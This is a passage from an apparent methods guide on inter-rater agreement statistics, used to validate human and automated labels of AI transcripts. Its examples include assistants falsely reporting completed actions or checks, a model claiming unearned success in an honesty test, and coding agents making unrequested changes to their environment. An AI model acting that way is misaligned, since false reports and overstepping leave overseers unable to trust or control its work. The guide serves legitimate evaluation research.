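**Gwet's AC1** assumes that raters usually know the answer and only sometimes guess (Gwet, 2008, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*). Chance agreement can then occur only on items where at least one rater guessed. Nobody can observe which items those were, so Gwet approximates their share as 4p(1 − p), where *p* is the pooled share of yes labels. This share equals 1 when half the labels are yes and approaches 0 as the labels become all yes or all no. A guess between two labels matches the other rater's label half the time, so chance agreement is half that share, or 2p(1 − p).

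In the example, the formula gives about 50 guessed transcripts (12.6% of the sample) and a chance agreement of 0.0629. AC1 is (0.975 − 0.0629) / (1 − 0.0629) = 0.973. The estimate of 50 is crude, because if half of all guesses match, 50 guessed transcripts should produce about 25 mismatches, and there were only 10. But this hardly affects the result. With 20 guessed transcripts, which would fit the 10 mismatches, AC1 would be 0.974.

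### Why the results differ so much

| Coefficient | How labels arise under "chance" | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater keeps their own share of yeses | 0.937 | 0.603 |
| Scott's pi | Both raters draw from the pooled labels | 0.937 | 0.602 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for pi, without replacement | 0.937 | 0.603 |
| Bennett's S | Yes and no are equally likely | 0.500 | 0.950 |
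| Gwet's AC1 | Raters guess on a small share of transcripts | 0.063 | 0.973 |

All five coefficients describe the same 400 pairs of labels, 10 of which are mismatched. Each coefficient equals 1 minus the ratio of observed mismatches to a reference number of mismatches. The reference number is about 25 for kappa, pi and alpha, 200 for S and 375 for AC1.

The gap is this wide because nearly all the labels are "no". When the two labels are about equally common, the different definitions of chance agreement give similar values. In a more balanced example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information and agree on 70. Kappa is 0.35, pi is 0.34 and S is 0.40, and Gwet's formula would give an AC1 of 0.45.

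The argument for AC1 is that kappa's baseline is unrealistic. People who read a transcript in which the assistant did everything it reported do not label it at random, so it seems harsh to subtract most of their 382 joint negatives as chance agreement. If the developer wants to know how often labels came from knowledge rather than guessing, and accepts Gwet's assumptions, 0.97 is a reasonable answer.

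The argument for kappa is that it distinguishes raters who read the transcripts from raters who don't. If neither rater opened a transcript and they said yes to 14 and 12 of them at random, their raw agreement would average 0.937. Kappa would be about 0, but S would be about 0.87 and AC1 about 0.93. The developer needs to know whether two people recognise the same false reports before scoring an auditor against their labels, and a coefficient that can reach 0.93 without anyone reading a transcript is a poor check on that.

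For this purpose, kappa or alpha is more useful than S or AC1, and positive agreement is useful to report alongside it because it needs no theory of chance. Publishing the four counts is better still. Two teams with identical tables could report an AC1 of 0.97 and a kappa of 0.60, and a reader with the counts can calculate either. *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019) provides a free R package that computes all of these, although not pi under its own name.

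### Graded scores

Some labels are scores, such as Petri's ratings from 1 to 10. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 6 and 7 as equal to one between 1 and 10. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) extends the coefficient so that researchers can give each kind of disagreement its own weight. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected if the raters kept their own label frequencies but labelled independently.

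*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) includes a table that shows how weighting disagreements by their size changes kappa. Two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and classified multiple sclerosis in each as certain, probable, possible, or doubtful to absent. They chose the same class for only 64 patients (43%), and ordinary kappa is 0.21. But in 33 of the 85 disagreements, the Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" and the other chose "probable". Kappa rises to 0.38 if each disagreement is weighted in proportion to the number of steps between the classes.

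The choice of weights affects the result. Krippendorff shows the same effect with alpha, which can also account for the distance between labels. For one small set of labels from four observers, alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are only names for categories, 0.815 if they are ranks, and 0.849 if the steps between them are equal. The developer should therefore fix the weights before seeing the labels.

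Turning scores into flags to compute a firing rate discards the distances between scores. With a cut-off of 7, scores of 6 and 7 count as a complete disagreement, while 1 and 6 count as a match. The measured agreement then depends on the cut-off. In the Winnipeg data, kappa is 0.34 if only "certain" counts as positive, 0.41 if "probable" counts too, and 0.42 if "possible" also does.

The rates can differ more than these kappas suggest. If only "certain" counts as positive, the Winnipeg neurologist's rate would be 56% and the New Orleans neurologist's 30% for the same patients. Someone reporting the share of certain cases would learn more from those two percentages than from a weighted kappa of 0.38. For a firing rate, agreement at the cut-off in use matters most. Weighted kappa is also useful because it helps show whether the raters disagree about the whole scale or only about neighbouring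 scores.

### More than two raters, and missing labels

With three or more raters, some can agree about a transcript while others don't. In 1971, Fleiss proposed counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three raters split two against one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that transcript is 1/3. Observed agreement is the average over all transcripts, and chance agreement is calculated from the pooled labels of all the raters.

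Fleiss called the result kappa, but Artstein and Poesio point out that it generalises Scott's pi, because it ignores which rater gave which label. For the two raters in the running example, Fleiss' kappa is 0.602, the same as pi. The name has caused a lot of confusion, so a paper that reports "kappa" for five annotators should specify which kappa it uses.

Krippendorff's alpha can be computed when the number of labels varies between transcripts, whereas Fleiss' kappa needs the same number for every transcript. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers judge how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances, on a scale from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Only 159 of the 200 possible judgements were present. Alpha uses every pair of judgements on the same article, so an article with only one judgement is left out. Alpha was higher when the scores were treated as ranks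 (0.76) than when they were treated as unordered categories (0.48), because most of the disagreements were only one step apart.

Alpha can handle missing labels, but treating "cannot tell" as missing can make agreement look better than it is. If one rater answers "cannot tell" whenever a transcript is difficult, alpha covers only the easier transcripts. The developer should keep "cannot tell" as a third category and count it as missing only where a label is absent for a reason unrelated to the transcript's difficulty, such as a file that failed to load.

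### An interval for kappa

The 0.603 comes from one random sample of 400, and another sample from the same 10,000 transcripts would give a different value, even with the same raters and the same definition. The bootstrap estimates how much the value would vary from sample to sample. A program draws 400 transcripts at random from the 400 in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Both labels stay with their transcript. The program calculates kappa for this new set, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

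In the running example, the interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.81. It is this wide because only 18 transcripts received a yes from at least one rater, and kappa depends almost entirely on how many of those 18 the raters agreed on. If the second rater had said yes to one more of the first rater's positives, kappa would have been 0.66.

Hayes and Krippendorff bootstrapped alpha on the newspaper data and found an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They also used the bootstrap to estimate the probability that the true alpha was below a chosen minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. Their program resamples pairs of judgements, but the ten pairs from an article with five judgements are not independent, so resampling whole articles would probably give a wider interval. With two raters and no missing labels, each transcript has only one pair, so this problem doesn't arise.

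Hayes and Krippendorff require the units to be independent for any measure of reliability. Several transcripts from one scenario are unlikely to meet this condition, because the raters may agree or disagree about all of them together. The remedy is to resample scenarios, keeping all the transcripts from each one together.

Suppose the 400 transcripts are ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, and all eight joint positives come from the same task. A draw of 40 tasks with replacement misses that task about 36% of the time. Those draws contain no joint positives, so their kappa is about zero. The lower end of the interval is therefore also about zero, because all the evidence that both raters can recognise the behaviour in the same transcript comes from a single task.

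### The Landis and Koch bands

Papers often translate kappa into words. The usual scale comes from the same article by Landis and Koch:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch introduced the labels to describe the neurologists' diagnoses in consistent terms. They offered no evidence that moving up a band makes data fit for a new purpose. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing that one example.

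Even there, the verbal labels depend on how the analyst groups the diagnoses. Agreement on the Winnipeg patients is "fair" with four classes (kappa = 0.21) and "moderate" after merging certain with probable and possible with doubtful (0.41), although neither neurologist changed a diagnosis. The bands also don't account for the base rate, which affects kappa. They were made for kappa, so someone who applied them to S or AC1 could call the agreement in the running example "almost perfect".

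The kappa in the example barely qualifies as "moderate" agreement, and its interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". A developer who reports only "moderate" hides that uncertainty.

Another common approach is to require a minimum value. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold in computational linguistics, and they cite earlier work showing that kappa and pi can fall on opposite sides of it for the same data. A minimum is easier to defend if the developer chooses it in advance, based on how much harm unreliable labels would do, and checks the whole interval against it. The interval in the example, 0.33 to 0.81, contains 0.67, so the developer can't show whether the raters meet that minimum.

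## What goes wrong when the behaviour is rare

In the running example, the two people answered "no" for about 97% of the transcripts. When one answer is this common, raw agreement is high almost automatically, and kappa depends heavily on how many positives the sample happens to contain.

### An auditor that never fires

Suppose the reference labels mark 12 of the 400 transcripts as positive, and the developer replaces its auditor with a program that answers "no" every time. The program matches the reference label on the other 388 transcripts, so its raw agreement is 97%, although it cannot detect anything. Because it never answers "yes", chance agreement is 0 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.97 = 0.97. This equals the observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

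Something very similar happened in a medical study. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small language models label chatbots' answers to simulated patients. One of the yes-or-no labels, Resource, covers answers that suggest a lab test, a specialist or another medical resource. The models nearly always said no:

| Pair of models | Raw agreement | Kappa |
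|---|---|---|
| Llama and Olmo | 97.58% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
| Olmo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

These figures are consistent with Llama labelling none of the answers "yes", Olmo labelling 2.42% "yes" and Qwen 3.78%. In that case, Olmo and Qwen must have labelled the same 1.22% of answers "yes", which gives the published kappa of 0.375.

Liu and colleagues attribute the high raw agreement to the imbalance in the data, and read the low kappas as a sign that the models disagree about which answers to label yes. The arithmetic supports this interpretation. Llama apparently labelled no answers yes, and of the answers that Olmo or Qwen labelled yes, only about a quarter got a yes from both. The comparison involves no human labels, so it doesn't show which model was right.

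### The same raters on different samples

Kappa avoids the first problem, but it can be much lower when the behaviour is rare, even if raw agreement is the same. The two people in the running example agree on 97.5% of a random sample, and their kappa is 0.60. Imagine that two people instead label 400 transcripts, half of which are positive. Each says yes to 200, and they disagree on 10. Raw agreement is still 97.5%, but chance agreement is only 0.5, so kappa is (0.975 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.95.

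The second pair may not be much more reliable, because the sample alone could account for some of the gap. To see how much, we can hold the raters fixed and change only the base rate. Suppose each of two raters has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, and that one rater's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

On a positive transcript, both raters label it positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and negative with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. On a negative transcript, they agree with probability 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. At a base rate of 3%, raw agreement is therefore 0.03 × 0.68 + 0.97 × 0.9608 = 0.952.

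Each rater says yes to 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 4.34% of transcripts. Chance agreement is 0.0434² + 0.9566² = 0.917, and kappa is (0.952 − 0.917) / (1 − 0.917), or 0.43 before rounding the inputs. The same steps at other base rates give:

| Base rate | Each rater's share of yeses | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.0% | 0.820 | 0.516 | 0.63 |
| 3% | 4.3% | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.43 |
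| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.03 |

The calculation also reduces to one formula, where *b* is the base rate and *y* is each rater's share of yeses:

kappa = b(1 − b) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (y(1 − y))

Raw agreement rises down the table while kappa falls almost to zero, although the raters' error rates stay the same. Kappa falls because of false positives. At a base rate of 0.1%, a pool of 10,000 transcripts contains 10 positives. Each rater correctly flags about 8 of them and wrongly flags about 200 other transcripts. Because the raters' mistakes are unrelated, only about 10 of the roughly 208 transcripts each rater flags are also flagged by the other.

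For a rare behaviour, kappa therefore depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. At a 3% base rate, raising both raters' sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.95 would increase kappa from 0.43 to 0.55. Raising their specificity from 0.98 to 0.999 instead would increase it to 0.76. A developer with a low kappa should probably start with the rulings on what does not count as a false report.

Real raters may not fit the assumptions of this calculation. Two people may overlook the same line in a long log, and such shared mistakes push kappa up. Sensitivity can also differ between samples if one contains cases that are easier to spot. But the calculation still shows that kappas from samples with different base rates cannot be used to compare how good the raters are.

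This applies even to two samples from one pool. In the earlier sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged transcripts, about 31% were positive. The two raters above would have a kappa of 0.67 on that sample and 0.43 on a random one. To estimate kappa for the whole pool, the developer has to weight each pair of labels by the number of transcripts it represents before filling in the two-by-two table.

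### Comparing and pooling criteria

The same problem arises when one study reports kappas for several behaviours. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could judge chatbots' responses to users showing signs of psychosis. They collected responses from four models to each of 16 messages based on clinical case descriptions, 64 responses in total. Two people and three automated judges each answered seven yes-or-no questions about every response, such as whether it validates the user's delusion, so each rater made 448 judgements.

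The two human labellers had a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements to form a consensus. Against that consensus, Gemini had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, each averaged over 25 runs. For individual questions, the values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Reese and colleagues chose kappa over the F1 score because they expected mostly negative judgements and considered kappa robust to imbalance. Kappa is safer in one respect, because a judge that gives the same answer every time scores 0, whichever answer that is. On F1, a judge that always says no also scores 0, but one that always says yes would score 0.95 on a question where yes is correct 90% of the time. However, kappa is only partly robust to imbalance, since it still changes with the base rate, as the calculation above shows.

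The three judges' majority vote had its lowest kappa, 0.34, on whether a response embellishes the delusion, and the paper suggests that this question is too abstract. That may be so, but kappa would also be lower if embellishment were rarer than the other behaviours, and the kappas alone don't show which explanation is right.

Pooling the questions can also make kappa higher than it is for any of them. Suppose the right answer is yes for 90% of responses on one question and 10% on another, and two raters answer at random in those proportions. Kappa is 0 on each question. If we pool the answers, raw agreement is 0.82 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.64, even though the raters know only which question usually gets a yes. Some of Gemini's pooled kappa of 0.75 could also come from differences between the questions, although Gemini clearly did better than these raters on at least one.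 Its kappa was 1.00 on whether the response fails to suggest professional help.

### When one rater says yes more often

Hayes and Krippendorff object that one-sided disagreement raises kappa, which statisticians call the bias effect. In the earlier example of 100 transcripts with 40 one-sided disagreements, kappa was 0.31. With 20 disagreements in each direction, it would be 0.20. The effect is negligible in the running example, where kappa is 0.602 if the 10 disagreements are split evenly and 0.604 if they are all one-sided.

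A large difference in how often raters say yes does more damage. In the medical study, another label, Manage, covers answers that recommend looking after the problem at home. Llama and Olmo agreed on only 31.08% of the answers, and their kappa was 0.000. The published figures are consistent with Llama saying yes to every answer. Its kappa is therefore 0 both on a label where it always agreed with the common answer and on one where it usually disagreed.

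Even less extreme differences in how often two raters say yes limit how high kappa can go. Suppose a strict rater says yes to 4 of 400 transcripts and a lenient rater says yes to those 4 and 12 others. Their yeses overlap as much as possible, but kappa is only 0.39. If each rater instead says yes to 10 transcripts, 4 of them the same, kappa is 0.38. Positive agreement is 0.40 in both cases.

The first pair mainly needs to agree on a threshold. The second pair may have different behaviours in mind, and the developer would have to read the 12 disputed transcripts to find out. A reader can tell the two cases apart from the counts (4, 12 and 0 compared with 4, 6 and 6) but not from either coefficient.

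### The dispute over low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa as a paradox in their 1990 article *High agreement but low kappa*. Researchers still disagree about whether the low kappa is misleading.

Some researchers treat a low kappa despite high agreement as an artefact of unbalanced labels. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), pairs drawn from four annotators labelled 485 app reviews and agreed on 95% of them on average, but kappa was only "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. The paper calls kappa "not meaningful" when labels are this unbalanced and relies instead on an AC1 of 0.945.

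Others use a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, known as PABAK (prevalence is the medical term for base rate). For yes-or-no labels, it is twice the raw agreement, minus 1, which is the same as Bennett's S. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) says that kappa "deflates mechanically" when one label dominates and that PABAK and AC1 correct for this. Its two annotators judged whether each of 12 cases showed what the paper calls drift. They agreed on 83.3% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.43 and a PABAK of 0.67.

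The other view is that the low value is accurate. If raters agree almost only on the common label, there may be little evidence that they can recognise the rare one, so the coefficient should be low. Liu and colleagues interpret their results this way.

The published percentages imply that, of the 12 cases, one annotator found drift in one and the other found it in that case and two more. The shared case is the only evidence that both can recognise the same drift. If the first annotator had missed it, kappa would have been 0 instead of 0.43, and PABAK would have been 0.50. Calling 0.43 deflated suggests that the true agreement is stronger, and one shared positive is not enough to show that.

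### Both sides on the running table

We can test the two positions by changing the running table in a way that ought to matter. Suppose both people had labelled "no" the 8 transcripts that they both labelled "yes", and the 10 disagreements stayed the same. The two people would then have no positives in common.

| | Original table | No joint positives |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.975 | 0.975 |
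| PABAK | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| AC1 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| Kappa | 0.603 | −0.012 |
| Positive agreement | 0.615 | 0 |

PABAK doesn't change, because it depends only on raw agreement. AC1 rises slightly, because yeses are now even rarer, which lowers its estimate of chance agreement. A developer who relied on either statistic would not learn that its raters had never agreed on a single false report.

AC1 also changes with the base rate. For the two fixed raters in the earlier calculation, it is 0.65 at a base rate of 50%, 0.95 at 3% and 0.96 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, about 96% of each rater's yeses are wrong, so AC1 is highest where the human yeses are least useful for scoring an auditor.

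So the charge that kappa is an artefact mostly fails here. There is also a mathematical reason to take a low kappa seriously. Write *a* for the joint yeses, *b* and *c* for the two kinds of disagreement and *d* for the joint noes. Then

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

When *d* is much larger than the other counts, the terms containing *d* dominate, and kappa approaches positive agreement, 2a / (2a + b + c). This is why kappa (0.603) is so close to positive agreement (0.615) in the running example. For a rare behaviour, a low kappa usually means that when one rater says yes, the other often says no.

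Kappa measures how well the raters agreed on the positives they found, but not how many they found, and its defenders go too far if they claim otherwise. Suppose both raters say yes to 1 of the 400 transcripts, the first alone says yes to another, and both say no to the other 398. Kappa is 0.67, higher than in the running example, but it rests on two transcripts instead of 18. Readers need the counts or a confidence interval to see how little data there is.

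### Checking whether imbalance explains a low kappa

A paper with high raw agreement and a kappa near zero may blame the imbalance. Sometimes the published figures are detailed enough to check.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, measured how often coding agents overstep a task, for example by changing files that nobody asked them to change. Four of their 11 measures rely on an automated judge. To test the judges, they drew 200 agent runs at random and had three people label each one, taking the majority vote as the reference label. These are the results for three of the measures:

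| Judge | Reading the right files | Environment integrity | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5%, kappa 0.85 | 92.5%, kappa −0.01 | 93.5%, kappa −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, kappa 0.08 | 98.0%, kappa −0.01 | 98.0%, kappa −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, kappa −0.01 | 74.0%, kappa −0.01 | 48.0%, kappa 0.01 |

Environment integrity covers unnecessary changes to the system the agent works in, such as installing packages, and resource exhaustion covers excessive use of computing resources. Do and colleagues say that both kinds of violation are rare, and that the near-zero kappas largely reflect the prevalence paradox rather than arbitrary guessing by the judges.

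With 200 runs, the raw agreement and kappa for each judge leave few possible tables. Since all three judges faced the same human labels, only one set of whole numbers fits each measure:

| Judge | Environment integrity: violations found | Other runs flagged | Resource exhaustion: violations found | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 1 | 14 | 0 of 3 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 1 | 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
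| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 1 | 51 | 2 of 3 | 103 |

The human labellers found one violation of environment integrity in 200 runs, and no judge flagged it. They found three cases of resource exhaustion. Only DeepSeek flagged any of these, and it also flagged 103 other runs. Violations were rare, as Do and colleagues say, but that doesn't make the kappas misleading. On these two measures, the sample contains no evidence that Gemini or Claude could recognise what the human majority recognised. DeepSeek's raw agreement on resource exhaustion was itself low, at 48%.

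Imbalance also cannot explain the results for reading files, because all three judges had the same base rate and one of them still reached 0.85. Judging from Gemini's figures, the less common label applied to about 13% of the runs. A judge that always gave the common answer would therefore have matched about 87%, slightly more than the 85% that Claude and DeepSeek matched.

This affects the benchmark's main results, because Do and colleagues used Gemini as their judge. They report that agents compromised the integrity of their environment in up to 53% of cases. In the validation sample, the human majority rejected all 14 of Gemini's flags for that behaviour. Those 14 flags may be unrepresentative, and the sample contains only one true violation, which is far too few to measure sensitivity. But the sample doesn't support the 53% figure, and the problem isn't visible in the 88.6% average raw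 agreement they report for Gemini.

### Reporting positive agreement with the counts

Webb, McColley and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*, recommend calculating several coefficients, because each makes different assumptions about how common a label is and how raters behave. They are concerned about rubrics that researchers develop on a small dataset and a language model then applies at scale, where a rare label may become common or the reverse. Reporting several coefficients is better than reporting one, especially if researchers would otherwise publish only a favourable one. But for two raters and yes-or-no labels, publishing the four counts lets readers calculate all of them.

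For the running example, the developer could report: "Of 400 transcripts, both people labelled the same 8 positive, the first alone labelled another 6 positive, the second alone labelled another 4 positive, and neither labelled the remaining 382 positive. Positive agreement was 0.62." Readers can then see that the agreement on false reports is based on 18 transcripts, that neither person was much stricter than the other, and that there are 10 disagreements to read.

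The two people agreed on 8 of the 18 transcripts that at least one of them labelled positive, or 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 66%. This interval corresponds to a positive agreement of roughly 0.39 to 0.80. It assumes that the transcripts are independent.

Positive agreement has some of kappa's weaknesses, so it should be reported with the counts. For the two fixed raters, it falls from 0.78 at a base rate of 50% to 0.45 at 3% and 0.05 at 0.1%, so, like kappa, it can't be compared across base rates. It is still easier to interpret than kappa.

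No agreement coefficient helps if the sample contains no positives. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), raters scored 11 benchmarks on eight dimensions and gave every one a zero for verification. Chance agreement is then 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero. The paper reports kappa as undefined and treats the 100% agreement as the real finding. That is reasonable for those 11 benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether the raters would agree on a benchmark that deserved a higher score.

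At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 400 transcripts has a 67% chance of containing no positives. If two people labelled such a sample and correctly answered "no" throughout, kappa and positive agreement would be undefined, while AC1 and PABAK would be 1. To learn whether the two people recognise the behaviour, the developer would need a stratified sample that oversamples transcripts likely to show it.

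## What to do when the human raters disagree

The two people in the running example disagreed on 10 of the 400 transcripts. Kappa and positive agreement measure how much they disagreed, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A rater who overlooked a line in a log needs to look again, while a case that the definition doesn't cover needs a new ruling.

### Comparing how often each rater says yes

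The quickest check is to compare how many transcripts each rater marked yes. Unequal totals suggest that the raters have different thresholds, as with the strict and lenient raters described earlier. If the totals are similar but each rater marked yes on transcripts where the other marked no, the cause is more likely to be slips, hard cases or different ideas of the behaviour.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give an example of unequal totals. They ran two classifiers, both candidates for keeping unsuitable questions away from a company's AI assistant, on 7,795 questions. Of these, 64 were flagged by both classifiers, 23 by only the first and 988 by only the second. McNemar's test, which checks whether the one-sided disagreements split more unevenly than chance would explain, left no real doubt that the second classifier flags more. But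 a difference in threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the second classifier would then have flagged everything the first did, and it missed 23 of those 87 questions.

In the running example, the disagreements split 6 to 4, and an exact McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.75. This is no evidence that the raters use different thresholds, but the test is weak with so few disagreements. Even a split of 8 to 2 would give a p-value of 0.11, so the developer has to read the transcripts.

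### Reading the ten disputed transcripts

Rereading ten transcripts takes under two hours. For each one, the developer asks both raters which passage they relied on, then sorts the dispute into one of three groups: missed evidence, a vague definition, or a case on which informed people differ. These results are invented:

| Transcripts | Who said yes | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First rater | The log shows that an upload failed, and the second rater overlooked it | Missed evidence |
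| 1 | Second rater | The same, but the first rater overlooked it | Missed evidence |
| 2 | One each | The action failed, then succeeded on a retry that the rater who said yes overlooked | Missed evidence |
| 2 | First rater | The assistant reports saving a file, and only then saves it | Vague definition |
| 2 | Second rater | The assistant passes on another agent's false report that the tests ran | Vague definition |
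| 1 | First rater | The assistant says it "double-checked" some figures, but it only restated them | Informed people differ |

Five of the ten disputes are slips, which the raters can settle by looking at the log together. Three of these five transcripts turn out to be positive and two negative. Four more disputes come from two gaps in the definition, which doesn't specify when the action must be complete or whose action counts.

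When raters disagree, it can be hard to tell whether the definition is vague or they have a real difference of opinion. One test is to draft a ruling and ask whether both raters accept it as a fair account of the behaviour. If they do, the definition was vague. If one of them follows the ruling but still thinks it is wrong, the raters disagree about what counts as a false report. For example, the developer can impose a ruling on whether a model that restated its figures can say it "double-checked" them, but this would not settle whether restating figures is a way of checking them.

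Researchers sometimes skip this sorting. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three people labelled messages from educational conversations after three rounds of calibration. On the messages all three labelled, their Jaccard similarity (the number of labels the raters share, divided by the number any of them used) was 0.52. The paper attributes the disagreement to variation inherent in the coding scheme, not to deficient coders. That may be right, but slips could produce the same figure. In the running example, where the same measure is 0.44, half of the disputes are slips.

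### Is it the instructions or the rater?

Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, tried to separate these two explanations experimentally. A language model played a text adventure and had to declare how its quest had ended. It often claimed success it had not earned, sometimes with a speech about how the journey had been meaningful. To count these speeches, Bronder had a language model pick out candidate passages, then ruled on each one under written conventions. Other raters then applied the conventions to 28 of these cases.

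A professional game designer said yes to 26 of the 28 cases, while two language models, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6-terra, said yes to 18 and 15. The published figures imply that Bronder said yes to 21. The designer rejected only two cases, so at most two could have been accepted by a model and rejected by the designer. That makes the gap between 26 and 15 too one-sided to be chance. The evidence that the designer was more lenient than Bronder is weaker. They disagreed on nine cases, with the designer saying yes to seven and Bronder to two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

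Bronder first suspected that the screens may have encouraged the designer to answer yes, because they showed cases one at a time with the relevant words highlighted. Bronder gave the same screens to another GPT-5.6 model, which marked 17 cases yes, close to the other models' counts and nine fewer than the designer's. This suggests that the format didn't cause the designer's higher count, although highlighting may affect people and models differently.

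The wording of the rules might also have caused the disagreement. An audit found that the designer's case screens stated the rules in expert shorthand, with a plain-language version only on the opening page, while the language models had the plain version throughout. The designer therefore ruled again on the nine disputed cases, this time with the plain version on view. Of the seven cases that the designer had accepted and Bronder had rejected, two changed to no. One of the other two changed from no to yes, which the clearer rules could not explain because they only excluded cases. The designer took 2.6 times as long per case.

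Bronder concludes that a rater's strictness is a matter of disposition, and that the test ruled out unclear rules as the explanation. Seven cases are too few to support this. Two of the seven yeses changed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 64% for the rate of change, and the designer may have been reluctant to reverse earlier decisions. Unclear rules probably don't explain the whole gap, because five yeses survived, but they could explain a good part of it. A better test would randomly assign several new raters to the shorthand or the plain version and give them all the same cases.

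### Remedies and their costs

The developer should compute agreement from the original labels before applying any remedy. Adjudication gives every transcript a single final label, so agreement computed afterwards is 100%, however much the raters disagreed.

Revising the definition is the right response to the four disputes caused by gaps in it. The developer can apply the new rulings to the existing 400 transcripts to improve the reference labels, but agreement on those transcripts would be inflated, as in a pilot round. To find out whether the revision helped, both people have to label new transcripts, and a further random 400 would take them another 133 hours and yield about 12 positives.

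Adjudication takes much less work. Suppose the developer rules that neither early reports nor passed-on reports count, and a third person says yes to "double-checked". The sample then has 12 positives: the original 8, 3 from the slips and this one. If the developer had ruled that both kinds of report count, it would have 16, so the final labels partly reflect the adjudicator's threshold. Adjudication also leaves the 390 agreed labels unchanged, including any that both people got wrong.

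If the person who wrote the auditor's prompt also settles disputes between raters, the reference labels may drift towards the auditor's for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people and a language model labelled open-ended responses, and one of the people had adapted the instructions into the model's prompt. On 100 random responses, the model's kappa was 0.71 with that person and 0.66 with the other. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference could be due to chance.

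Taking the majority vote of three raters spreads the decision more evenly. If each rater has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, and their errors are independent, the majority has a sensitivity of 0.896 and a specificity of 0.999. The third rater needs to label only the 10 disputed transcripts, since a third vote can't change the other 390. However, the developer should mix in some undisputed transcripts so that the third rater doesn't treat every case as borderline.

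Majority voting can also make labels less accurate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that a majority recovers the true label only if raters are right more than half the time on both positives and negatives. If each of three raters spots only 40% of false reports, their majority vote spots 35%.

The remaining option is to keep the disagreement and report the distribution of answers. This requires more than two raters, because two can only show that a transcript is disputed. Kraus and Kroll had 80 participants judge 50 questions on which their two classifiers disagreed, with about 16 answers per question. At 16 readings per transcript, the 10 disputed transcripts would take about 27 hours, compared with over 1,000 hours for all 400.

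### When more than one answer is defensible

Whether a distribution of labels is worth collecting depends on what the raters disagree about. Kraus and Kroll distinguish between observable content, such as a word count; patterns that a definition mostly captures; and judgements that depend on people's backgrounds and beliefs, such as whether language is sexist. They treat disagreement about observable content as noise to remove, and disagreement about the other two as partly information to keep. If the log shows that an upload failed, a 50–50 split over whether it did only shows that some raters missed it. A split over whether an assistant was manipulative may show how much its users would disagree about it.

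*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater may find more than one label reasonable. It divides the variation in human labels into differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to choose one label when they would accept several.

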